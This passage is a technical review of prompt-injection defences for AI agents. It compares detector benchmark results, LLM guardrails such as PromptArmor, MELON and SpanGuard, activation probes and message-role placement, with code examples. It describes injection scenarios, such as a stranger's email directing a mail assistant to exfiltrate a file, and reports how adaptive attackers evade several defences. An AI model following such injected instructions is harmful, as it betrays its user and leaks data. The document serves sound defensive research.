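| Detector | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | Flagged, AgentDojo | Flagged, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
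| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The last two detectors date from 2026, and their developers built them for content that reaches agents. The older detectors ranked in a similar order in Meta's own AgentDojo test. When each detector was allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and ProtectAI's model prevented 22.2%.

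### Hosted detection services

Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer detection as an API call, so the developer doesn't have to run a model. In 2025, Microsoft's Prompt Shields took the user's prompt and a list of documents in separate fields and returned a yes or no for each, without a score that would let the developer set a threshold. Google's Model Armor let the developer set the minimum confidence level for acting on a detection to low, medium or high. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails offered several filter strengths, but for some API calls it looked for prompt attacks only inside tags that the developer placed around the input. If the developer tagged the user's question but not the emails retrieved to answer it, those calls did not check the emails.

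Independent measurements of these three services are scarcer than those of open models. *Passing the Test You Trained On* leaves commercial services out of its comparison because they are closed. Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for a competitor, Lakera Guard. Lakera advertises false positive rates of 0.1% to 0.2%, from an internal benchmark with the detector tuned for each customer. In tests by others, it flagged 12.4% of the harmless NotInject texts and 17.4% of the harmless prompts in another collection. The gap shows how much a vendor's figure depends on tuning, and a new customer should ask whether the figure applies before any tuning. Sending mail to an outside service also discloses it to the provider, which may rule out a hosted detector for medical or legal correspondence.

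### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda tested how well detectors carry over to data unlike their training set. They trained several kinds on the 694 texts mentioned above, which came from three public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts. They used another 149 texts from the same collections to choose each threshold and 149 more for testing. Then they kept the thresholds fixed and moved to three unfamiliar datasets:

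- 768 texts, half of them harmful requests and half ordinary instructions
- 678 texts, half of them injections and half harmless texts from NotInject that look like attacks
- 3,986 texts from a general benchmark of injections and harmless prompts

Every experiment was repeated with three random splits of the training collections, and the table shows the average share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate. The first detector uses only word frequencies, and RoBERTa is another small transformer. ProtectAI's model was not trained on the 694 texts.

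| Detector | Familiar data | Harmful requests | Injections and look-alikes | General injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

The two transformers caught almost everything on familiar data but less than a third of the attacks in the general benchmark. ProtectAI's model caught almost nothing among the look-alikes but did best of the four on the general benchmark. DeBERTa's 60.0% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 37 points, so a single training run could produce a much better or much worse detector.

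These percentages also overstate how well the detectors work, because Akinrele and Gowda found the 5% point separately on each dataset. Their results at thresholds fixed in advance are more realistic. They scored these with macro-F1, an average over attacks and harmless texts that reaches 1 when every answer is right. RoBERTa fell from 0.95 on familiar data to 0.75, 0.64 and 0.64 on three other datasets. The word-frequency model did best on the look-alike set, with 0.81, probably because the attacks in that set use distinctive words.

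The study's training set is tiny compared with those of released detectors. The first unfamiliar dataset contains harmful requests rather than injections, so part of the drop on that dataset comes from the change of task.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* attributes such swings to the form of the training texts. A detector works on text that resembles those texts in form, and training on the attack's wording helps much less. PIGuard leads on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks later planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and an audit found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five main sources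 it examined.

Detection rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Some BIPIA injections ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and every other detector caught at most 20%. Such an injection may only spoil an answer, but the result shows how much these detectors depend on text that sounds like an attack.

### False alarms on harmless agent traffic

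In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a message that the password has been updated, and PIGuard gives this message a score of 1.00. If the application withholds the message, the user's task fails even though no attacker was involved.

An agent reads several tool outputs per task, so false alarms add up. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's model flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would stop 69.1% of tasks. PIGuard flagged almost as many outputs, 29.5%, but would stop 59.8% of tasks. If false alarms were independent, an average of three and a half outputs per task would lead either classifier to stop about 71% of tasks. Both results are lower, especially PIGuard's, partly because false alarms cluster in the same tasks and partly because tasks differ in length.

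False positive rates on ordinary prose don't predict these failures. ProtectAI's model flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. Results on one agent benchmark were a better predictor of results on the other, and detectors ranked in roughly the same order on both.

Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would also flag none in about one such sample in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless texts.

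Addagada's Semalith paper reports a very different result for Prompt Guard 2. The larger model flags 96% of the 208 harmless prompts in AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests to agents, while Semalith flags none. Addagada licenses Semalith commercially and so has a stake in the comparison. The inputs also differ, since AgentHarm contains users' requests and the university study used tool outputs. Even so, 96% is hard to reconcile with other measurements on prompts. *Prompt Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2% on NotInject, whose texts are meant to provoke such errors. Developers considering either model should test both on their own traffic.

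Security teams are likely to see more false alarms than most users, because their ordinary work involves the vocabulary of attacks. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tested them on harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on its ordinary test (1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms), but it flagged about a third of the security prompts. None of the three could reach an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the security prompts, at any threshold. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar artificial examples, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained.

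Some false alarms come from formatting, which is easier to fix. AgentDojo returns data as a list of field names and values. Removing the field names reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection at the default threshold. Sheltron, another detector, accepts a label for the type of text it is given. Labeling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Detectors that were weak on such text remained weak with cleaner formatting. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections.

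Some harmless texts will always resemble injections because they contain real instructions. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool output telling the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent changing the user's password needs to follow that instruction.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

A deployed detector has to use a threshold chosen before the attacks arrive. Many published scores use a threshold chosen afterwards, separately for each test set, using the correct labels. Such a threshold is fitted to the quirks of that set, including how high its harmless texts score.

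Goehausen and Sousa measured how the choice of threshold affects the scores of their own detector, Gate. They chose a single threshold for 16 datasets with 12,111 texts in total, keeping the overall false positive rate at 1%. They also adjusted the threshold on individual datasets to match the false positive rate a competitor had published for them. On BIPIA, Gate's F1 score rose from 80.2% with the single threshold to 91.9% with the adjusted one, which moved it past the best published competitor, at 88.0%. On a dataset of role-playing prompts, the score rose from 74.6% to 83.6%.

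Matching false positive rates makes sense because a detector that flags more harmless texts will usually catch more attacks too. But Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same texts used for scoring is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates the result. Their BIPIA sample also had only 125 texts, so a few answers visibly change the result. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also takes each 1% threshold from the harmless texts in its test, and its author acknowledges that this weakens the detection figures.

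Even a threshold chosen properly on separate data may be unstable. When Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times with different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold copied from a model card or an earlier training run may therefore have a quite different effect.

A developer can set a threshold without example attacks by scoring 10,000 harmless texts from the application's own traffic and choosing the threshold that flags the ten highest, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%. They then check that rate on a later batch and measure detection on attacks planted in the same kind of text. The threshold needs rechecking whenever the model, the tools or the format of their output changes.

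### Security, usability and delay in a tutoring application

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared defences for a programming tutor that gives hints and is supposed to withhold complete solutions. The attacker is the student, so the injections are direct. The test had 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, all synthetic, in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Maiorano's own pipeline combines pattern rules with checks on structure and on the markers around the student's code. NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, used a large language model to judge each question.

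| Defence | Attacks missed | Harmless questions flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 69.7% | 0.0% | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's pipeline | 46.3% | 0.0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |

Maiorano concludes that the pipeline suits a tutor best because it never blocks a legitimate question and adds almost no delay. The paper's tests of other settings weaken that conclusion. With its threshold raised from 0.031 to 0.05, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless questions and missed 40.7% of attacks, fewer than the pipeline. In its most permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails also flagged no harmless questions and missed 2.4% of attacks. The pipeline's remaining advantages are speed and cost. NeMo's permissive setting took about 200 milliseconds longer than its usual one, which Maiorano estimated to cost $12.50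 per 1,000 questions.

The threshold of 0.031 also shows how hard it is to calibrate on a small sample. Maiorano chose it on separate data to keep false positives at or below 1%, but the rate in the test was 3.6%, or four of 111 harmless questions. With a sample this size, even a result of zero means the true rate could be as high as 2.7%.

The pipeline missed 25.1% of the English attacks and 73.5% of the Portuguese ones. The difference arose mainly because many Portuguese phrasings had no matching rule.

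Maiorano then sent the 171 attacks that the pipeline had missed to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100 without revealing any code. A simple pattern-based program judged the replies and may have overlooked subtle leaks. The tutor had its own instructions to withhold solutions, so the share of attacks a detector misses can be much higher than the share that succeed.

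## Detectors built on a language model

Unlike a small classifier, a general-purpose language model can take the user's request into account when it checks an email from a stranger, and a developer can describe in plain words what it should look for. This requires at least one more model call for each text or tool call, and the checking model may itself follow the instruction it is supposed to find. Some detectors use a model to judge whether a text contains an injection, and others check how a model behaves after reading the text.

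### Asking a model to find the injection

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, place a second model, the guardrail model, between the agent and its tools. When the mail assistant opens the stranger's email, PromptArmor works as follows:

1. The application sends the email to the guardrail model and asks whether it contains an injected instruction. Knowing the user's task helps the guardrail model notice instructions that look harmless on their own.
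2. If the answer is yes, the guardrail model copies out the injected passage.
3. Ordinary code finds that passage in the email and deletes it.
4. The agent receives the rest of the email.

In July 2025, Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with agents running on GPT-4.1. They used four kinds of attack and counted an attacker's goal as met if any of the four succeeded.

| Guardrail model | Harmless outputs flagged | Injections missed | Attack success rate |
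|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

GPT-4.1 followed the injections in more than half of the cases when it acted as an agent, but it detected nearly all of them when its only task was to look for them.

PromptArmor's accuracy depends heavily on the guardrail model. GPT-3.5 hadn't learned the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of injections until the prompt defined it. The definition also raised its false positive rate from 0.06% to 11.24%. The open Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 63% of harmless outputs. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of injections instead. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind.

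*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) splits detection among three model calls to try to get better answers from small models. A "prosecution" model argues that the text is an injection, a "defence" model argues that it is harmless, and a "judge" model reads both arguments and gives a verdict. The first two calls can run in parallel. In October 2025, Wu and Maslowski compared CourtGuard with a single judge on 5,000 attacks from a public contest to hijack an email assistant and on 330 harmless texts from NotInject.

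| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | Harmless texts flagged, single judge | Harmless texts flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms than a single judge but missed many more attacks. CourtGuard produces an argument in favour of every attack, and a small judge model may accept that argument. Wu and Maslowski themselves conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall. It also needs a third as many calls.

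### Checking for a known answer

A model that is easily hijacked can serve as a detector if it has no tools that could do harm. In known-answer detection, the application generates a random key, such as seven letters, and asks the detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then appends the suspicious text, such as an email. If the reply contains the key, the application treats the text as clean. If the key is missing, something in the text probably diverted the model.

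The key has to be random and secret, because an attacker who knew or guessed it could have the model print it. The check takes one extra call per text and returns a yes or no for the whole text, without locating the injection.

An ordinary model is a mediocre detector of this kind. It sometimes fails to repeat the key when the text is harmless, and sometimes repeats it despite an injection that would hijack the agent. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports false positive rates of up to 10%, and says the method missed up to 21% of attacks whose wording a program had optimized. The paper proposes training the detection model to be easier to hijack.

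The training is a game between the detection model *g* and a simulated attacker. Let *d* be the test instruction with key *k*, *x* a clean text and *x′* a text with an injection. The application's own model is *f*, its instruction is *s*, and *y* is the output the attacker wants from it. The error ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x*)) is small when *g* is likely to reply with the key. The objective is then

min over *g* of: mean { max over *x′* of [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x′*)) − α·ℓ(*y*, *f*(*s*, *x′*)) ] } + β·mean { ℓ(*k*, *g*(*d*, *x*)) }

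In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for a text that makes both errors small, so that the detection model *g* still repeats the key while the application's model does what the attacker wants. In the outer minimization, the defender changes *g* so that it fails to repeat the key on those texts. The last term keeps *g* repeating the key on clean texts. Without it, training could minimize the objective by making *g* never repeat the key. The weights α and β balance the parts, and both are 1 by default.

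Nobody can solve this exactly, so the training program alternates between the two moves for three rounds. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which would cost $0.90 to rent. In April 2025, with Mistral 7B as the detection model, DataSentinel had a false positive rate near zero and missed at most 7% of attacks across nine existing kinds. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the application's model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

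The design fails when the attacker's task is the same kind as the user's. For example, if the application rates the sentiment of reviews and the attacker only wants a different rating, the attack can be misleading data with no new instruction. When the two tasks were of the same kind, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks adapted to it.

DataSentinel also did much worse on agents. Shi and colleagues, three of whom helped develop it, found that it missed 49% of AgentDojo's injections. Liu and colleagues had trained it on short texts to summarize and tested it on tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. Tool outputs look quite different from the text in those tasks.

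### Rerunning the agent without the user's task

MELON runs the agent itself a second time. The idea is that a legitimate tool call depends on what the user asked for, whereas a hijacked agent makes the attacker's call whatever the user wanted. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, apply this at each step of the agent's work:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual, and the application holds them back.
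2. In a second run, the application replaces the user's task with a neutral one, which asks the model to summarize the collected tool outputs and carry out any instructions in them.
3. The application stores every tool call that the second run proposes, without executing any.
4. It turns the calls from both runs into short descriptions and compares them with an embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. If a proposed call resembles any stored one closely enough, the application stops the agent.

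With the stranger's email in the inbox, the agent proposes a file search in the second run and then a message to the outside address. If it proposes the same search in the normal run, the calls match and the agent is stopped. If it ignores the injected paragraph in the normal run and writes the summary, no calls match and the user gets the summary. Unlike a detector that only reads the text, MELON doesn't stop the agent when an attack fails.

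MELON needs the stored calls because the two runs may reach the attacker's task at different times. The normal run often finishes part of the user's task first, while the second run can start on the attacker's task immediately. For outgoing email, MELON compares only the recipients because the wording varies between runs.

The second run doubles the number of model calls, although it can run in parallel with the first. The 2025 AgentDojo results average four kinds of attack:

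| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 48 of them the attacker needed no tool call, for example because the goal was to make the assistant recommend an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect these. In another ten, the normal run reused information it had already fetched, while the second run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match.

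### Asking which text caused a tool call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's experiment. It keeps the user's task, weakens the outside text and checks whether the tool call disappears. One reason the paper gives for this approach is an injection that got past PromptArmor because it was worded like a routine company procedure. But the action it led to, sending the company's chat messages to an outside site, had nothing to do with the user's request.

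When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard has a language model rewrite the tool outputs, turning structured data into plain sentences and commands into statements about what the text requests. In an example from He and colleagues, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending one. The agent's model then chooses its next step again, with the same request and history of actions but the rewritten outputs. Keeping the history fixed prevents small differences in earlier steps from adding up to a different plan.

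The original call must then survive a comparison:

- If the second run doesn't use the same tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.
- If the second run makes an identical call, AttriGuard lets it through.
- If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the proposed call fits the user's task.

A blocked call returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues. In the mail example, the rewritten email only mentions that someone wants a file forwarded. An agent asked for a summary should then no longer search for the file, so AttriGuard would block the search.

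At each step with a tool call, AttriGuard runs the agent's model a second time and makes one or more calls to rewrite new outputs, sometimes followed by a call to the judge. On AgentDojo, the average time per task rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. In March 2026, AttriGuard stopped all attacks of four fixed kinds on both models. Its protection depends on how strongly it rewrites the outputs. With GPT-4.1 mini, 12% of attacks succeeded when it turned structured data into sentences without also rewriting the commands.

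Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, avoid most of the extra cost by checking only privileged calls, such as sending or writing, and by using a small model for the check. For a proposed call *Y*, they measure the influence of a piece of the input *X*:

influence(*X*) = [ log P(*Y* | whole input) − log P(*Y* | input without *X*) ] / length of *Y*

A piece of the context has a large influence on a tool call if the call becomes much less likely without it. CausalArmor flags a tool output when its influence exceeds the influence of the user's request minus a margin τ. At τ = 0, it flags any output that influenced the call more than the user's request did. For example, if a user asks for a summary and a stranger's email tells the assistant to send a confidential file to some address, the assistant would have almost no reason to send the file without the email, but would still have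 a reason without the user's request.

When the detector flags a call, a language model cleans only the output that caused the flag. The application also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, because that reasoning may already contain the attacker's plan, and the agent chooses again. An unflagged call requires one batch of readings by a small model such as Gemma 3 12B. Kim and colleagues use a small model in place of the agent's own because repeated queries to a large model are expensive and some APIs don't return the probabilities. They therefore measure what would influence the small model, which may differ from what influenced the agent.

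### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the vectors the model computes while it processes text. TaskTracker, developed by researchers at Microsoft, records the activations after the model has read the user's request (*h*₁) and again after it has also read the outside text (*h*₂). A linear classifier then computes a weighted sum of the difference:

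*z* = *w* · (*h*₂ − *h*₁) + *b*

Training on clean and injected texts sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The classifier turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1, and a high score suggests that the email has given the model a new task.

Attention Tracker instead uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. It measures how much weight the original instruction receives in selected parts of the network. An injection draws attention away from the instruction, so a low value suggests an injection. Neither TaskTracker nor Attention Tracker needs another model to write an answer. TaskTracker needs a model to process the request alone for comparison, while Attention Tracker can use the weights that the agent's model already computes when it processes its input.

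An ordinary API customer can't use these probes on the agent's model, because the API returns text, not activations. The model's provider can, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. A customer could instead have a small open model read the same email and probe that model, but the result would only show whether the email diverted the small model.

Shi et al. and Zhu et al. left Attention Tracker out of their comparisons because most agents run on closed models, so the AgentDojo results here include no figure for it. *AgentArmor* (2025) lists detectors that use a model's internal states, as Attention Tracker does, among those that attackers can evade by adapting their prompts.

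### Instructions the user has authorized

A user might ask the mail assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's message about setting up a shared calendar. The assistant should carry out those instructions, so a detector that removes every instruction would break the task. The detector has to decide whether the text contains an instruction for the assistant and, separately, whether the user authorized it.

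MELON has trouble with such requests, because the colleague's steps lead to the same tool calls with or without the user's task. With GPT-4o, it raised false alarms on nine harmless AgentDojo tasks (9.28%), and in each one the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks. That is fair for a to-do list on a public web page but less so for a colleague's message, and in both cases the user's task goes unfinished.

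He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user leaves the whole decision to text that an attacker can edit. They removed these cases, and attacks that need no tool, from their AgentDojo tests, for a total of 62 out of 944 pairs. They still count cases of partial delegation. If a user asks to mail Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page's language may determine which of them gets the mail, but text on the page doesn't authorize mailing Carol.

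Measuring what influenced an action doesn't show whether the user authorized it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases around actions such as a bank transfer to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a legitimate tool. The user authorized the same transfer both times. They scored the cases with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure because the original code was not available.

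In all 24 cases, the transfer looked more like an attack when the number came from the tool. With Llama as the scoring model, this harmless change moved the score toward the attack side by an average of 1.18, and an unauthorized transfer scored only 0.53 further in that direction. With the threshold set to flag no authorized action, the score caught 25% of unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. These figures are for the score alone; in CausalArmor, a flag leads to cleaning and a new attempt, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily stop the transfer.

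Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on prepared tool calls from the same cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized calls and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard lets identical calls through without consulting its judge, and 138 of 240 unauthorized calls passed this way, compared with 70 of 240 authorized ones. The judge therefore reviewed fewer unauthorized calls than authorized ones, though it blocked a larger share of those it reviewed.

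AttriGuard looked better in complete runs of 14 tasks with conflicting outside text. The attacker's outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The agent still did what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 unauthorized calls that AttriGuard blocked, but failed to after all nine of the authorized calls it blocked. The tested version also had a fault that let the next batch of calls run unchecked after certain blocks. As a result, 18 of 168 privileged calls went unchecked, and two of those carried out the attacker's action. Developers who add any such check should test that it still runs after it has blocked a call.

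In October 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed in *SPANGUARD* to separate the search for instructions from the decision about authority. They argue that small models fail as guardrails mainly because they have to search a long text and judge the user's intent at the same time. SpanGuard therefore first cuts each tool output into blocks, without deciding whether anything in them is malicious.

It builds the blocks from left to right. A language model reads the current block, and the program calculates how surprising the first token of the next unit, usually a sentence, is:

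surprise = −log P(first token of the next unit | current block)

If the surprise is below a threshold, the unit joins the block; otherwise it starts a new one. A paragraph that breaks off from an invoice query to address an assistant is likely to be surprising, so it gets its own block. Developers can set the threshold using harmless tool outputs alone.

The model then checks each block separately. It receives the user's task, the tool call that fetched the text and the field where the text appeared. It first checks whether the block directs the assistant to do something. If so, it checks whether the user's task authorizes that directive. Its prompt specifies that a third party has only the authority the user delegated to it. SpanGuard removes a block if the model finds an unauthorized directive or fails to give a valid answer.

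In one test, 18.33% of attacks succeeded when the model answered a single question about injection, and 0.83% succeeded when it answered the two questions separately. In another, leaving out information about the block's source raised attack success from 0.32% to 3.65%.

SpanGuard still depends on how precisely the user delegates. If the user says "do whatever this message asks", an injected step falls within the literal request. The application can't recover a limit the user never set, though it can restrict which tools the task may use.

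### Withholding the email or removing the passage

After detecting an injection, the application can withhold the stranger's whole email or remove only the offending paragraph. Withholding the email is safer, since it also removes any injected text that the detector missed. But if the rest of the email contains a genuine question about an invoice, the user's summary will leave it out. An attacker who can add text to a shared document could also hide the whole document from the user by adding text that triggers the detector.

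Wang and colleagues compared units of different sizes using the same judging model:

| Unit judged and removed | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Judgements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool output | 0.00% | 19.59% | 6.8 |
| Block | 2.06% | 69.07% | 36.8 |
| Single sentence | 21.65% | 53.61% | 114.4 |

Removing whole outputs stopped every attack but also kept users from completing most of their tasks, because injections in AgentDojo are often in data that the task needs. Judging single sentences took three times as many judgements as judging blocks, but it let about ten times as many attacks succeed, and users completed fewer tasks under attack. A sentence from the middle of an injection may look harmless without the sentences around it.

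An application can remove an injected passage from a document in two main ways. It can divide the document into segments and drop those that contain injected instructions, or it can use a trained model to extract the injected text and then delete it. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both.

Extraction has a practical difficulty, because a model rarely copies text perfectly. PromptArmor therefore searches for the extracted words in order and allows any characters between them. A stricter version allows only spaces and punctuation, so it can't delete other words along the way:

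```python
def remove_passage(text, extracted):
    words = re.findall(r"\w+", extracted)
    pattern = r"\W+".join(re.escape(w) for w in words)
    cleaned, count = re.subn(pattern, "[passage removed]", text)
    return cleaned if words and count else None
```

If the function returns `None`, the detector reported an injection but the code couldn't find it. The application should then withhold the whole text, because passing it on would deliver the injection.

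Removing an injection works best before the agent has read it. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTSYS* that an injection stays in the agent's history, where the model reads it again at every later step. In undefended AgentDojo runs with four rounds of tool calls, 60.5% of attacks succeeded when the injection arrived in the first round and 15.4% when it arrived in the second. An application that detects an injection late therefore has to remove it from the history, along with any reasoning based on it.

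The mail assistant can withhold the whole message or remove only the injected passage, depending on the sender. If the email comes from a stranger, the same person wrote the injection and the text around it, so the application loses little by withholding the message and telling the user. If a colleague's report quotes a web page with a hidden instruction, removing the passage preserves the colleague's work. In both cases the application should keep the original for the operator and mark the gap so that nobody thinks the edited text is complete.

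### Results on the same benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested most of these designs on AgentDojo against six fixed kinds of attack. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, and guardrails that need their own language model used open models with about seven billion parameters. The last column gives the delay each defence added.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Added delay |
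|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.79% | 73.68% | 73.81% | – |
| DataSentinel | 17.30% | 61.05% | 70.32% | 2.64 s |
| CausalArmor | 3.33% | 72.63% | 83.02% | 0.35 s |
| AttriGuard | 2.86% | 64.21% | 71.90% | 19.29 s |
| PromptArmor | 2.54% | 66.32% | 83.97% | 0.86 s |
| MELON | 0.63% | 65.26% | 53.49% | 8.94 s |
| SpanGuard | 0.32% | 70.53% | 74.60% | 3.89 s |

The percentages imply about a hundred attacks of each kind, far fewer than AgentDojo contains, so the two completion columns probably cover different tasks. With so few attacks, small differences between the defences mean little. SpanGuard's developers also chose the size of the guardrail models, and that size suits SpanGuard, which was designed for small models. PromptArmor let no attacks through with GPT-4.1 as its guardrail in 2025, and a developer who can afford a strong model has less need to divide the text into blocks. CausalArmor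 looks attractive because it is fast and has little effect on ordinary tasks, but Ahad and colleagues' cases are a reason to test it on tasks where the agent has to look up recipients or account numbers.

All of these attacks were fixed in advance. He and colleagues also ran an automated attacker that knew the defence and could make 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, it succeeded in 82.0% of cases against MELON, 29.5% against PromptArmor and 6.6% against AttriGuard. Shi and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 0.34% against PromptArmor under an adaptive attack, but they selected five general attack templates, whereas He and colleagues' attacker searched for a new text in each case. In Wang and colleagues' version of this test, one search method succeeded in 12.9% of cases against SpanGuard and 9.7% against AttriGuard, while another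 succeeded in none against SpanGuard and 19.4% against AttriGuard.

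## Marking which text the model may obey

Besides looking for malicious text, an application can mark how much authority each piece of text has. Model APIs already let it do this through the type of message that carries the text.

### Message roles

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types of several APIs into three levels of authority. For two of the APIs, the levels look like this:

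| Level | OpenAI Responses | Anthropic Messages |
|---|---|---|
| System | System and developer messages | System instructions |
| User | User messages | Ordinary content in user messages |
| Tool | Function call outputs | Tool result blocks inside user messages |

A developer message contains the instructions of whoever built the application. In Anthropic's API, a tool result is a labelled block inside a user message, but it has tool-level authority. Ordinary text in the same message has the user's authority.

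Inside the model, these levels are only role markers in the same token sequence as the text, and nothing checks permissions. An operating system blocks an unauthorized program from changing a protected file, whatever the program does. A model has only learned from training examples which markers usually come before text it should follow.

Ye and colleagues measured how much role markers affect a model's internal representation of text. They trained probes on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could only learn the effect of the marker. In a conversation about gardening with correct markers, the probes gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was still 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found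 the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most.

The levels are also coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), role labels are fixed when the model is trained, so a developer can't add a new one. The mail application may have recorded that one message comes from a verified colleague and another from a stranger, but both reach the model as tool results.

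### Where to put the email

A developer who wants the morning's mail summarized might add it to the system prompt:

```python
# Wrong: the stranger's text gets the operator's authority
response = client.responses.create(
    model=MODEL,
    instructions=OPERATOR_RULES + "\n\nToday's mail:\n" + mail_text,
    input=user_request,
)
```

The stranger's paragraph now has the same label as the operator's rules. A model that respects the levels perfectly would have every reason to follow it. The correct version keeps the rules constant and returns the mail as the result of the tool call that fetched it:

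```python
# Right: the mail arrives as the output of a tool
history.append({
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": call.call_id,
    "output": mail_text,
})
response = client.responses.create(
    model=MODEL,
    instructions=OPERATOR_RULES,
    tools=TOOLS,
    input=history,
)
```

Pasting the mail into the user's message is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Retrieval systems often do this when they put retrieved passages next to the user's question. Making the search a tool avoids this, but the application still has to escape any forged role markers in the mail.

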